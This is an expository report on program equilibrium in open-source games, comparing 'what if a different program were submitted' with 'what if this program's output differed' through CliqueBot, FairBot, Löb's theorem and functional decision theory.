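# Changing the program or changing its output: two counterfactuals in games with visible source code

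## Two different "what if" questions about a program

In an open-source game, which some researchers call a program game, each player submits a computer program, the programs read each other's source code, and the moves they return determine the players' payoffs. The idea dates from the 1980s, and several people have reinvented it since, as Caspar Oesterheld of Carnegie Mellon University explains in the AXRP podcast episode *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*. It is attractive because programs that can read each other sometimes cooperate where players who choose their moves directly would not.

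Any explanation of that cooperation compares what a program did with one of two alternatives: what would have happened if the same program had returned a different move, or what would have happened if someone had submitted a different program. These comparisons are easy to confuse, and in an open-source game they can lead to opposite conclusions.

### The game and its open-source version

The usual test case is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate (C) or defect (D) without seeing the other's choice. Each cell below lists the row player's payoff, then the column player's.

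| | C | D |
|---|---|---|
| **C** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **D** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting earns 5 instead of 3 against a cooperator and 1 instead of 0 against a defector, so it earns more whatever the other player does. Two players who reason this way end up with 1 each, though both would have earned 3 by cooperating. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) requires only that the four payoffs keep the order 5 > 3 > 1 > 0, not these exact values.

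The open-source version keeps this table as its base game and lets programs make the moves. Call the programs p and q. Write p(q) for the move that p returns after reading q's code, and q(p) for the move that q returns after reading p's. Each program has a designer, meaning whoever chose to submit it, and the designer collects the payoff for the resulting pair of moves:

U₁(p, q) = u₁(p(q), q(p))

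Here u₁ is the first player's payoff in the table above, and U₁ is the first designer's payoff from the pair of programs. p occurs twice on the right-hand side, once as the code that runs and once as the text that q reads, so replacing p with another program can change both moves.

In *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) describe this as a higher-level game between the designers. They mean human institutions as well as software, since one company can read another's bylaws.

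The formula only works if every program returns a move. Duclaux and colleagues admit only programs that halt against every permitted opponent, while *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) also allows a default move, such as D, to be assigned to a program that never halts. Some programs also need their own source code, for instance to compare it with the opponent's. The rules of the game can supply it, or the designer can write a program that reproduces its own text, which is called quining.

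### Four programs

Four simple programs come up repeatedly. This report uses the names given to them in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014).

- **CooperateBot** ignores its input and returns C.
- **DefectBot** ignores its input and returns D.
- **CliqueBot** returns C if the opponent's source code is identical to its own, and D otherwise.
- **FairBot** searches for a proof, in a formal system of arithmetic, that the opponent cooperates with it. It returns C if it finds one and D if it does not.

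FairBot cooperates only if it finds a proof that its opponent cooperates. If the formal system is sound, meaning that it proves only true statements, no opponent can defect against FairBot and still get its cooperation. In its pure form, FairBot searches through infinitely many proofs. A practical version stops at a length limit, and if that limit is too low, the search can miss the proofs it needs. Critch and colleagues point out that a search limited to ten characters cannot even establish that DefectBot defects. The rest of this report assumes that the limit is high enough not to matter.

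FairBot cooperates with a copy of itself. This is less obvious, because each copy cooperates only if it can prove that the other one does. Barasz and colleagues prove it using a result in logic called Löb's theorem.

Working through every pairing gives these payoffs for the designer of the row program:

| Own program | against CooperateBot | against DefectBot | against CliqueBot | against FairBot |
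|---|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| DefectBot | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| CliqueBot | 5 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| FairBot | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

### The program question

The program question is what would have happened if the player had submitted a different program. We answer it by specifying the replacement p', keeping the opponent q fixed, and computing U₁(p', q). In the table, this means comparing entries within a column. Game theorists make this comparison when they ask whether a pair of programs is stable. For example, *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) defines a program equilibrium as a set of programs in which no player does better by changing only their own.

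The designer could have submitted p', and the computer would then have run it. Once we specify p', we can compute the payoff.

Suppose p cooperates with q, and someone asks what would have happened if p had defected. The question doesn't specify which program would have replaced p. Many programs defect against q, and they may earn different payoffs. For example, Oesterheld mentions a program that cooperates if the fifth character of its opponent's code is an "a". The rules allow this program, though nobody has reason to submit it. Against it, a program that always defects earns 5 if its own fifth character is an "a" and 1 otherwise.

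This also happens with opponents that respond only to behaviour, so it isn't just an artefact of string-matching. Barasz and colleagues describe TrollBot, which cooperates with a program if it can prove that the program cooperates with DefectBot. DefectBot does not cooperate with itself, so it earns 1 against TrollBot. A program that cooperates when it reads DefectBot's code and defects against everything else also returns D to TrollBot, but it earns 5.

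The question "what if a program that defects had been there?" is incomplete until someone specifies which program. Even a cosmetic edit counts as replacing the program. Critch points out in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) that adding a comment to one copy of CliqueBot, which he calls by another name, makes the other copy defect against it.

### The output question

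In the output question, we keep the programs p and q exactly as written and consider what would follow if p(q), which is in fact C, had been D.

The table has entries for CooperateBot playing CooperateBot and for DefectBot playing CooperateBot, but none for CooperateBot returning D. That is impossible, because CooperateBot's code and the rules of the programming language fix its output, just as the rules of addition fix 6288 + 1048 at 7336. The comparison comes from Yudkowsky and Soares, in *Functional Decision Theory* (2017). In their theory, an agent chooses by asking what would follow if its decision procedure had a different output, so they cannot avoid the difficulty of reasoning about an impossible output. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) describes the agent as asking what would happen if f(x) = c when in fact f(x) = b.

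Philosophers call this kind of supposition a counterpossible, and researchers in this setting often call it a "logical counterfactual". It differs from an everyday counterfactual such as "if the glass had fallen, it would have broken", because a slightly different history could have made the glass fall without violating any law of logic. It also differs from supposing a hardware fault. A stray cosmic ray could make a computer print D while running CooperateBot, but the computer would then have failed to execute the program. The program's output, meaning what its code specifies, would still be C.

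The simplest "if A then B" in ordinary logic, the material conditional, cannot handle this supposition. It means "not A, or B", so it is true whenever A is false. Because CooperateBot does not return D, "if CooperateBot returns D, its designer gets 5" is true, and it would still be true with 1 or a million in place of 5. Only the conditional about the move the program really makes carries any information, and comparing two moves requires an informative conditional for each.

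*Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) shows how a conditional that is true only because its "if" part is false can lead to a wrong recommendation. Take three actions, High, Med and Low, worth 3, 2 and 1, and a program whose code always returns Low. A procedure for finding the program's best action goes through the outcomes from best to worst and, for each, looks for an action that provably leads to it. Arithmetic proves that the program does not return Med, so it also proves "if the program returns Med, the outcome is 3". If the procedure checks Med before High, it recommends Med, which is worth only 2. A program that reasons this way about itself can find a valid proof that an action turns out badly, where the proof is valid only because the program does not take that action. Such proofs are called spurious proofs.

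Probability does not obviously solve the problem either. Someone who knows the code assigns probability zero to "CooperateBot returns D", and the standard definition of conditional probability would then require dividing by zero.

The output question may still be meaningful. Soares and Fallenstein give the example of P = NP, roughly the claim that any problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. It seems clear that internet cryptography would fail if this claim were true, and saying so still seems to make sense even if somebody proves the claim false. Yudkowsky and Soares similarly note that mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, even though either the conjecture or its denial is probably contradictory.

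These examples are of limited help. Nobody knows whether the twin prime conjecture is true, so a mathematician who supposes it false is supposing something that might be true. But anyone can read CooperateBot's code and see that it cooperates, so supposing that it defects means supposing something known to be false. Yudkowsky and Soares call the lack of a satisfactory account of counterpossible reasoning the main drawback of functional decision theory compared with causal decision theory.

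### Two copies of CooperateBot

The two questions differ in how respectable they are, and they can also have different answers. The simplest example is CooperateBot against CooperateBot, where each designer gets 3.

In the program question, one designer replaces a copy of CooperateBot with DefectBot. The other CooperateBot ignores what it reads and still cooperates, so the designer who switched gets 5 instead of 3.

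For the output question, we keep both copies in place and suppose that this code, reading this input, returned D. Both moves in the game are the value of one expression, CooperateBot(CooperateBot), so changing that value changes both moves. The outcome becomes mutual defection and the payoff drops from 3 to 1, so cooperation is the better output.

Someone could object that the supposition should change only one of the two machines. Under causal decision theory, the standard theory on which an agent weighs only what its act would cause, the other copy's move is held fixed because the first copy's move does not cause it. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) works through the calculation for two identical programs. With the payoffs used here, if the other copy cooperates with probability x whatever the first does, cooperating earns 3x and defecting earns 5x + (1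 − x), or 1 + 4x, so defecting is better for every x. At x = 1 the payoffs are 3 and 5, the same as for the program question.

The agreement is a little misleading, though. Replacing a copy with DefectBot gives two programs that do return different moves. The causal calculation gets its 5 by imagining that two identical deterministic programs return different moves on the same input, which is also impossible. Yudkowsky and Soares say that the causal theorist changes one instance of the action, whereas they change the output of the function that every instance computes. In this report, the output question is about the function.

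Soares and Fallenstein also point out that the best choice depends on when the programmer edits the code. They agree that a programmer who can alter one copy after the copying but before the game should make it defect. But they hold that a programmer writing an algorithm that will face a perfect copy of itself should make it cooperate. For the constant programs here, the second case means comparing two CooperateBots, which get 3 each, with two DefectBots, which get 1 each. Cooperation does better, and the comparison involves nothing impossible. This case differs from the program question defined above in that the edit changes both copies instead of one.

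The output question is an odd one to ask about CooperateBot, which doesn't consider any alternatives. Soares and Fallenstein raise the same worry about their program that always returns Low, and wonder whether a rock with "Low" written on it would count as an agent. The CooperateBot example still shows that the two questions can have different answers, whether or not the output question makes sense for so simple a program.

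### Two FairBots

Now let FairBot play FairBot. Both cooperate and each designer gets 3.

If one designer switches to DefectBot, the other designer's FairBot reads DefectBot's code, looks for a proof that it cooperates, finds none because the claim is false, and defects. The designer who switched gets 1, as would a designer who switched to any other program that defects against FairBot. A replacement that cooperates earns at most 3. No program therefore does better than FairBot here, and the answer to the program question favours cooperation. Unlike in the previous case, the opponent reads the replacement and responds to it.

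The output question has the same answer. Both moves are the value of FairBot(FairBot), so if that value were D, both programs would defect, for a payoff of 1.

This second answer depends on the two programs being identical. FairBot also cooperates with differently written versions of itself. Let F₁ and F₂ be two such versions, and suppose that F₁(F₂) were D. F₂ searches for a proof that F₁ cooperates. If the formal system still proves only truths in the supposed situation, there is no such proof, so F₂ defects and F₁'s designer gets 1. But the existence of the proof is also a fact of arithmetic, as fixed as F₁'s output. If we keep that fact unchanged, F₂ finds the proof and cooperates, so F₁'s designer gets 5.

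The supposition leaves open which of these facts to give up. Soares and Fallenstein ask more generally which laws of logic a program would violate by returning something other than what it returns. Yudkowsky and Soares want everything that depends on the output to change with it, though they say that working out such dependencies in general is perhaps the largest open problem for their theory. If F₂'s proof search counts as a prediction of F₁'s move, their rule gives the answer 1, and cooperation is still the better move. The program question has no comparable gap, because the computer runs F₂ on the replacement program.

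### What is in dispute

FairBots cooperate with each other, and cooperation is the better choice under both questions, so their cooperation alone cannot show which question explains it. One explanation is that each program reads the other and would respond to a replacement, so the designers have no reason to switch programs. Another is that the two programs' moves are logically linked, so a program that compared its own possible outputs would rate cooperation higher. Both explanations appear in the literature. Barasz and colleagues present their result as one about program equilibrium, which concerns replacements, but they also say that the essence of the problem is counterfactuals like "what would they do if I did this".

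Another disagreement is whether answering the program question makes the output question unnecessary. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that it does not. They imagine an agent in Newcomb's problem that asks what would happen if it used a different decision function. In this problem, a predictor has put a million dollars in a box only if she expects the agent to take that box and leave behind a second one containing a thousand dollars. She studied the agent's actual function, so to get the right answer, the agent has to imagine her predicting as if that function had behaved like the replacement, which is the output question again.

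An open-source game differs from that story in a way that may matter a great deal. The opponent reads whatever program the designer submits, so we can suppose that the opponent reads a different program without supposing anything impossible. This helps a designer who has not yet submitted a program. It is less clear whether this helps a program that is already running and must still return a move when the opponent already has its code.

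## The view that choosing a program is an ordinary choice in a larger game

On one view, cooperation between programs that read each other can be explained without any special kind of counterfactual. The players are the designers, and each makes a single choice, which program to submit. To explain why two CliqueBots cooperate, we show that neither designer would have earned more by submitting a different program. This explanation considers only programs that a designer could have submitted, so it doesn't need to consider what CliqueBot would have earned by returning D with its code unchanged.

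### From self-recognising programs to program equilibrium

The idea grew out of a difficulty with playing the Prisoner's Dilemma only once. When two people play it repeatedly, each can cooperate until the other defects and then defect in return, and the threat of this can keep both cooperating. If they play only once, neither can punish the other afterwards. As van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge explain in *Program equilibrium* (2011), each player would like to make her commitment depend on the other's, and the hard part is defining such a commitment precisely.

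Game theorists worked on this before anyone brought in computers. Halpern and Pass (2018), in *Game Theory with Translucent Players*, trace the idea to von Neumann and Morgenstern, who considered a player who has somehow found out the other's strategy. In the 1960s Nigel Howard let players choose "meta-strategies", which are rules for responding to the other player's strategy. But the other player may have such a rule too, so one needs rules for responding to rules, and so on without end. Programs avoid this regress because a program is also text, so one program can take any other as input without anyone having to define a further level.

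Preston McAfee in 1984 and J. V. Howard (a different Howard) in 1988 each described a program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself. J. V. Howard thought that replacing people with programs tends to "make a philosophical problem much clearer", and he proposed dropping the assumption that the players are rational and instead giving each program its opponent's code as data. According to van der Hoek and colleagues, the program he actually presented was written in BASIC and prints "Same Program" when it receives its own text and "Different Program" otherwise.

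Moshe Tennenholtz formalised this in game theory in 2004. He defined program equilibrium and proved a general theorem about which outcomes it can support. His program for the Prisoner's Dilemma is CliqueBot. Adam Kalai and colleagues published a similar formalism in 2010, mainly to represent commitments between human institutions, such as legal contracts. Tennenholtz lets the programs randomise while they run, whereas Kalai and colleagues keep the programs deterministic and let the players randomise when they choose one.

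Both approaches fit the higher-level game between designers that Critch and colleagues describe. In that game, each designer chooses a program's source code rather than choosing to cooperate or defect. The designers' payoffs depend on what the programs do when run on each other's source code.

### What the definition supposes

Written out in full, a pair of programs (p, q) is a program equilibrium if, for every program p' that the first designer could submit,

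u₁(p(q), q(p)) ≥ u₁(p'(q), q(p'))

and if the matching inequality holds for the second designer and every replacement q'. This is an ordinary Nash equilibrium, meaning that no player gains by changing only her own strategy. The strategies just happen to be programs.

The left side contains the two moves of the actual game, and the right side contains the two moves after the replacement. If the programs halt, anyone can find each of the four moves by running a program on a text. The expression p(q) appears only on the left, with its true value. If p returns C against q, the claim that p' returns D against q does not contradict this, any more than 7 + 6 = 13 contradicts 7 + 5 = 12. The comparison therefore does not require us to suppose that a fixed program returns something it does not return.

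A question can have a definite answer that is hard to find. Critch and colleagues, for example, describe a program that cooperates unless it finds a proof, within some length limit, that the opponent defects, and they work out what it does against DefectBot. With the ten-character limit mentioned earlier, it finds no proof, so it cooperates and its designer gets 0. If only the limit changes, to a billion characters (about 200,000 pages), the program finds the proof and defects, and its designer gets 1.

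Cases like this lead them to doubt that designers are usually in equilibrium. They argue that if designers cannot foresee the outcome of even one game between two fully specified programs, it makes little sense to model them as having settled on best responses to each other. This seems right to me as an objection to using program equilibrium to predict what people will submit, but not as an objection to the definition.

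### Checking that two CliqueBots are an equilibrium

Let K be the text of CliqueBot, and let both designers submit it.

1. Each copy compares the opponent's text with its own, finds them identical and returns C. Each designer gets 3.
2. Now suppose that the first designer submits p' instead, where p' differs from K in at least one character.
3. The second designer's K compares the texts, finds a difference and returns D, whatever p' does.
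4. If p' returns C, the first designer gets 0. If p' returns D, she gets 1.
5. Both payoffs are below 3, so she loses by switching. The same argument applies to the second designer.

The check covers infinitely many replacements, and we didn't need to know how any of them works. To earn 5, a designer would need a program that defects against K while K cooperates with it. No such program exists, because K cooperates only with K, which does not defect against itself.

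In the base game, defection gives you a higher payoff because the other player's move stays the same whichever move you choose. Here the opponent has read the program, so a designer who switches from K to DefectBot also changes the move her program faces. Every switch lowers her payoff by at least 2.

### The folk theorem

The same construction supports many outcomes besides mutual cooperation. Tennenholtz's general result is called a folk theorem, after similar theorems about repeated games. Halpern and Pass sketch a short proof of it.

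The theorem needs a floor for each player, which is the lowest payoff that the opponent can hold her to when she responds as well as she can. For the first player this is

v₁ = min over b of max over a of u₁(a, b)

where a is her move and b is the opponent's. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, her best response earns 5 if the opponent cooperates and 1 if the opponent defects, so her floor is 1. The theorem then states that any pair of moves giving each player at least her floor is the outcome of some program equilibrium.

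For the proof, suppose the designers want the moves a₁ and a₂. Both submit the same program, which compares the opponent's text with its own. If the texts match, the program plays a₁ as the first player and a₂ as the second. If they don't match, it punishes the opponent with the move that holds her to her floor. When both designers submit this program, the outcome is (a₁, a₂). A designer who submits anything else gets at most her floor, which is no more than she gets from (a₁, a₂). CliqueBot is the special case in which both planned moves are C and the punishment is D.

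Of the four outcomes in the Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation and mutual defection meet the condition. The other two don't, because the lone cooperator gets 0.

Tennenholtz extends the theorem to programs that randomise, which allows unequal outcomes. Suppose the plan is for the first program always to cooperate and for the second to cooperate half the time. On average the first designer gets 1.5 and the second gets 4. Any other program would give the first designer at most 1, so she has no reason to switch. The second program could cooperate as rarely as one time in three, in which case the first designer would average exactly 1 and the second about 4.33.

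### Three programs in one table

CliqueBot makes the equilibrium easy to check, but it defects against nearly every opponent. A table with CooperateBot, DefectBot and FairBot better shows the choice a designer faces. Each cell lists the row designer's payoff, then the column designer's.

| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | FairBot |
|---|---|---|---|
| **CooperateBot** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 | 3, 3 |
| **DefectBot** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
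| **FairBot** | 3, 3 | 1, 1 | 3, 3 |

If CooperateBot is left out at first, a designer facing DefectBot gets 1 whether she submits DefectBot or FairBot. If she faces FairBot, she gets 1 with DefectBot and 3 with FairBot. FairBot therefore weakly dominates DefectBot, because it never does worse and sometimes does better.

This stops being true once CooperateBot is a possible opponent. DefectBot earns 5 against it, while FairBot proves that it cooperates, cooperates in return and earns only 3. The better program now depends on whom the designer expects to meet. Let c, d and f be the probabilities that the opponent is CooperateBot, DefectBot and FairBot. The average payoffs are:

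- DefectBot: 5c + d + f
- FairBot: 3c + d + 3f

FairBot does better than DefectBot exactly when f, the chance of meeting FairBot, is greater than c, the chance of meeting CooperateBot. The chance of meeting DefectBot doesn't affect the comparison, because both programs earn 1 against it. For example, if the probabilities are 20% for CooperateBot, 50% for DefectBot and 30% for FairBot, DefectBot averages 1.8 and FairBot averages 2. CooperateBot never does better than FairBot, and does worse whenever there is a chance of meeting DefectBot.

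The table has two equilibria, one in which both designers submit DefectBot and one in which both submit FairBot. Both remain equilibria even if the designers may submit any program, because no program earns more than 1 against DefectBot or more than 3 against FairBot.

These equilibria are less stable than the CliqueBot one. A designer facing FairBot loses nothing by submitting CooperateBot instead of FairBot, and if enough designers do this, DefectBot becomes the better choice. When the opponent is CooperateBot with probability c and otherwise FairBot, DefectBot averages 1 + 4c, which is more than 3 when c is greater than one half.

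The payoff entry for two FairBots depends on a theorem of logic, but the designer only needs the number. Once the table is filled in, choosing a program is like choosing a move in any ordinary game.

### The programmers' game

Patrick LaVictoire (2012), in *Decision Theories*, describes a tournament in which programmers submit code and collect the prizes. The programs can read each other's source code but keep no memories between rounds. A programmer's entry may face other programmers' entries, special algorithms such as one that always cooperates, and exact copies of itself, whose prizes the programmer does not collect.

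LaVictoire uses this setting to compare decision theories, treating each as a program that someone might submit. For each available move, the first candidate assumes that it returns that move and tries to deduce the payoff. This is the output question applied to the program itself, so spurious proofs can mislead it.

A reader objected in the comments that the programs' own game is ill-posed. The reader argued that the way a player makes decisions should lie outside the game, but here the opponent can inspect and react to it. No decision theory could then be the correct one for every program. For any candidate theory, there could be a population of opponents that defect against programs using it and cooperate with all others. With the payoffs used here, a program that follows the theory gets at most 1 against these opponents, while any other program gets at least 3.

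The commenter's remedy is to step back to "the programmers' game", which is well posed. A programmer assigns probabilities to the programs hers might meet, then submits the program with the highest expected payoff against them. The comparison of f with c above is a small example. The commenter grants that assigning the probabilities is difficult, since the other programmers are doing the same thing, but regards this as the usual difficulty of games. The commenter makes an exception for programmers who can read each other's minds, since that would only move the problem up a level.

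A commenter in the thread cites LaVictoire's answer from a footnote to the next post in the series. LaVictoire argues that an agent trying to maximise its own payoffs would not punish opponents for their decision theory, so agents that do should be less common in practice. In another reply, a commenter accepts that visible source code makes this a different game from the Prisoner's Dilemma, but only in the way that the repeated game differs from the single one. The commenter gives the Cold War as a real example, where each side had spies in the other's government.

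The answer about punishment is weaker than it looks. CliqueBot defects against every program with a different text, even if that program would cooperate. A designer who cares only about her payoff can still submit CliqueBot, because every other program gets a lower payoff against another CliqueBot. Programs that react to an opponent's code rather than its behavior are therefore reasonable entries in the designers' game, and the commenter is right that no single program is best against all of them.

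It can still make sense to ask how a running program should reason. A programmer may want to submit a program that reasons about its situation, perhaps because she cannot list the games and opponents in advance. She then has to decide how it should reason, which was LaVictoire's original subject. She can judge her answer by how much the program earns in the programmers' game, but she still has to work out the reasoning herself.

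### Too many equilibria

One objection to the designers' view is that program equilibrium rules out too little. Mutual defection is an equilibrium, as are mutual cooperation and many unequal outcomes. A designer therefore can't work out which program to submit just from knowing that no designer would gain by switching.

Even designers who agree on mutual cooperation can fail to get it. J. V. Howard already noticed that even a few extra spaces make a program count as a different one. Suppose there are n versions of CliqueBot that differ only in their spacing, and each designer picks one at random. They match with probability 1/n and get 3 each. Otherwise both programs defect and they get 1 each. The average payoff is

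3/n + (1 − 1/n) = 1 + 2/n

which is 2 for two versions and 1.2 for ten. Every matching pair is an equilibrium, and the designers would be happy with any of them, but they have to land on the same one.

Disagreement about terms has the same effect. If one designer submits the program for equal cooperation and the other submits the program for the 1.5 and 4 split, the texts differ, so both programs punish. Each designer then gets 1, which is less than either would have got by accepting the other's plan.

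Van der Hoek and colleagues point out that no general procedure can decide whether two programs behave identically, which limits the obvious fix of comparing what programs do instead of how they are written. They propose a more restricted language in which a strategy is a decision tree whose branch conditions can refer to what the other players do. A player can then write "cooperate if the other player cooperates" directly, and two such strategies can reach mutual cooperation without having the same text.

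The repair creates a problem for anyone who relies on the program question. That question asks for the payoff from a pair of programs, so it has an answer only if the pair determines a single outcome. In this language, an outcome is "coherent" if the conditions in each player's strategy justify that player's moves. When both strategies are "cooperate if the other cooperates, otherwise defect", mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both coherent. If we change one of them to "cooperate if the other defects, otherwise defect", no outcome is coherent. Van der Hoek and colleagues identify a condition under which there is exactly one coherent outcome, and show that checking whether any exists is computationally hard in general. Programs that run and halt avoid this problem, since running them produces one pair of moves.

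A defender of the designers' view can accept most of this. Repeated games have a folk theorem too, and nobody concludes that their players must reason about impossible events. Designers can deal with multiple equilibria in the usual ways, by talking beforehand or following a convention. They can also submit a program like FairBot, which cooperates with many differently written opponents. The output question would not help them choose a version of CliqueBot either, because it takes both programs as given.

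The objection does limit what the designers' view explains. That view explains why two CliqueBots are stable once submitted, but not why anyone should expect to find two identical CliqueBots.

### Beliefs about how others would respond

Another objection is that the program question also relies on a debatable counterfactual. When we ask what would have happened if the first designer had submitted p', we assume that the second designer would still have submitted the same program, and in some situations that is false.

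Halpern and Pass study "translucent" players, who may believe that if they changed their strategy, the others would change theirs. Their example is two firms deciding whether to sue each other. Suing brings a small reward and being sued carries a large penalty, so the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each firm must discuss its decision with its board, and the discussion may leak. If a firm believes that a leak would make the other firm sue as well, it may be rational not to sue. With a reward of 1 and a penalty of 20, not suing is rational if the probability of a leak is above 5%.

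In their formal model, a function specifies, for each situation, what the situation would have been if a given player had switched to a given strategy. A player is rational if, by her own beliefs, her present strategy earns at least as much as any alternative would earn in the situation the function assigns to it. Game theorists usually assume the special case in which a player's switch leaves the other players' strategies and beliefs unchanged. The model gives the standard results under that assumption, but without it cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma can be rational, because a player may believe that the other would match her move.

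The same thing can happen between designers. Suppose that both plan to submit CooperateBot. This is not a program equilibrium, since either could switch to DefectBot and get 5. But say the first designer believes that her switch would leak with probability ε, and that the second designer would then switch to DefectBot too. Switching now earns her

5(1 − ε) + ε = 5 − 4ε

on average, which is less than 3 if ε is greater than one half. Whether she should switch depends on what she believes about the other designer, and the definition of program equilibrium leaves no room for that belief.

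Visible source code removes most of the guesswork. A firm in the lawsuit example can only form an opinion about how its rival would react, whereas q's code specifies how q reacts to p'. The first designer must still assume that the second wouldn't rewrite q in response to the first's change of mind. This is as safe as the same assumption in any other game if the designers submit their programs independently and in secret, but not if one can see or predict the other's choice. Either way, the belief concerns an event that could happen, so this objection doesn't support the output question.

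The model of translucent players also differs from program equilibrium in the punishments that can hold an agreement together. Halpern and Pass require that players are rational, that each believes the others would still be rational if she switched, that each believes the others would go on believing this, and so on. If the players also know each other's strategies, there can be fewer outcomes than the folk theorem allows, because a player can no longer expect a punishment that would be irrational to carry out.

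One of their games shows the difference. Two players each announce a whole number, say from 1 to 3. Both receive the smaller of the two numbers, and if the numbers differ, whoever announced the larger one gets an extra 0.5. The players can sustain an agreement to announce 2 by both submitting a program that announces 2 against a copy of itself and 1 against any other program. A player who deviates by submitting a different program then gets at most 1.5, less than the 2 she would have had.

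Announcing 1 never earns more than 1, though, while every other number earns at least 1.5, so a player who expects her opponent to stay rational will not believe the threat. Once neither player expects a 1, announcing 2 earns exactly 2 while announcing 3 earns at least 2.5, so both announce 3.

This makes no difference to mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because the punishment is defection, which is the better move in the base game anyway. Both approaches allow mutual cooperation and mutual defection.

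The disagreement over the number game is about when the choice is made. For Tennenholtz, the designer chooses once, and a threat that nobody triggers does not lower her payoff. The program that carries it out makes no further decision. Halpern and Pass instead ask whether punishing would be rational for the player who does it, which treats that player as still having a choice when the time comes. If they weaken their requirement, so that players believe in each other's rationality as things stand but not necessarily after a switch, every outcome that gives each player at least her floor becomes possible again.

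## What cooperating programs prove or simulate about each other

Program equilibrium compares a program with its possible replacements, but the definition doesn't describe what a program does while it runs. If programs cooperate because they work out what would happen if they defected, then taking the designers' view doesn't remove the question of what would happen if the output changed, because the programs themselves have to answer it. CliqueBot doesn't have to, since it only compares its opponent's source code with its own. Programs that cooperate with a wider range of opponents compute more, and we have to look at those computations to see whether they include the result of defecting.

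### FairBot and Löb's theorem

Two FairBots cooperate, which is surprising because each one's search seems to depend on the other's. Critch and colleagues gave a version of this puzzle to about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty. After five minutes of discussion in small groups, around 95% guessed that the search would find nothing and the program would defect.

The guess is wrong because of a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955. Take a formal system that includes Peano Arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers, and write □X for "the system has a proof of X". Löb's theorem states:

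If the system proves □X → X, then it proves X.

A sound system proves only truths, so □X → X is true for every X. But by Löb's theorem, the system can prove □X → X only when it also proves X. For example, if X is a contradiction such as 0 = 1, then □X → X amounts to the claim that the system is consistent, and by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency.

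The proof of the theorem uses a self-referential sentence L: "if L has a proof, then X". Assume that the system proves □X → X.

1. Suppose L has a proof. Then the system can also prove that L has a proof, by checking it.
2. L and "L has a proof" together give X, so X has a proof.
3. By the assumption, X is true.
4. Steps 1 to 3 show that if L has a proof, then X. The system can carry out this argument itself, and its conclusion is L, so L has a proof.
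5. Now that L has a proof, steps 1 and 2 give a proof of X.

To apply this to FairBot, let F₁ and F₂ be two versions of it, possibly written differently. Let A be the sentence "F₁ cooperates with F₂" and B the sentence "F₂ cooperates with F₁". Barasz and colleagues, who credit Vladimir Slepnev with the first proof, argue as follows.

1. F₁ cooperates if B has a proof, so □B → A. F₂ cooperates if A has a proof, so □A → B. The system can prove both from the code.
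2. Therefore, if A and B both have proofs, both are true: (□A and □B) → (A and B).
3. A proof of "A and B" yields a proof of each: □(A and B) → (□A and □B).
4. Putting these together, □(A and B) → (A and B).
5. By Löb's theorem, the system proves "A and B".

Both searches therefore succeed, and both programs cooperate. The argument relies only on what the code does, so it also works for versions written in different programming languages. The versions can even use different formal systems if those systems have enough in common.

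Soundness rules out a proof that a defecting program cooperates, so no replacement earns more than 3 against FairBot. The pair is therefore an equilibrium.

FairBot searches for a proof that its opponent returns C when it reads FairBot's code, and in this game the opponent does. The conditionals in step 1 describe how the code responds to a successful search, and both searches succeed. FairBot never derives a payoff for returning D or compares it with the payoff for returning C.

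FairBot's code doesn't include the payoffs. Oesterheld points out on AXRP that we could rename the two moves "A" and "B". A program that returns A if it can prove that its opponent returns A, and B otherwise, will return A against a copy of itself, whether A stands for cooperation or defection. The designer brings in the payoffs by choosing which move the program tries to prove its opponent will make.

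### Proving that cooperation implies cooperation

A program can also search for a proof that if it cooperates, its opponent cooperates too. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. Critch and colleagues call this program CIMCIC, roughly "cooperate if my cooperation implies cooperation". It looks much closer to considering the consequences of its moves.

Oesterheld uses this program as his simplest example of a proof-based program because it doesn't need Löb's theorem to cooperate with an exact copy of itself. Against a copy, both halves of the conditional it tries to prove are the same sentence. "If X, then X" has a very short proof, so both copies find it and cooperate. Critch and colleagues nevertheless use a version of Löb's theorem to prove that the copies cooperate.

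Löb's theorem is still useful when the two versions have different texts. Let A now be the statement that the first version cooperates with the second, and B the statement that the second cooperates with the first. A proof of "A and B" gives proofs of "if A, then B" and "if B, then A", so if "A and B" is provable, both programs cooperate. This is the same step as line 4 of the FairBot argument, and Löb's theorem then implies that both programs do cooperate.

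An opponent cannot exploit CIMCIC either. CIMCIC cooperates only when it has proved that if it cooperates, the opponent does too, so whenever CIMCIC cooperates, the opponent also cooperates. As with FairBot, no replacement program earns more than 3 against CIMCIC, and two copies of CIMCIC are an equilibrium.

The conditional in this search is a material one, which differs from a counterfactual, as DefectBot shows. CIMCIC defects against DefectBot, so "if CIMCIC cooperates, DefectBot cooperates" is true. It is absurd as a claim about what DefectBot would do, since DefectBot always defects. CIMCIC gets a good result here only because it finds no proof of this true sentence. If it found one, it would cooperate while DefectBot defected, which would make the sentence false, and a sound system can't prove a false sentence.

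The same reasoning protects CIMCIC against every opponent. If a proof of the conditional worked by showing that CIMCIC defects, CIMCIC would find the proof and cooperate, contradicting it. A sound system therefore has no such proof for CIMCIC to find.

Small changes to the program remove this protection. Critch and colleagues also define DIMCID, which is meant to avoid exploitation by defecting first. It defects if it finds a proof that its own cooperation implies the opponent's defection, and otherwise cooperates. Critch and colleagues say that DIMCID and CooperateBot cooperate with each other, but Duclaux and colleagues report that Löb's theorem refutes this.

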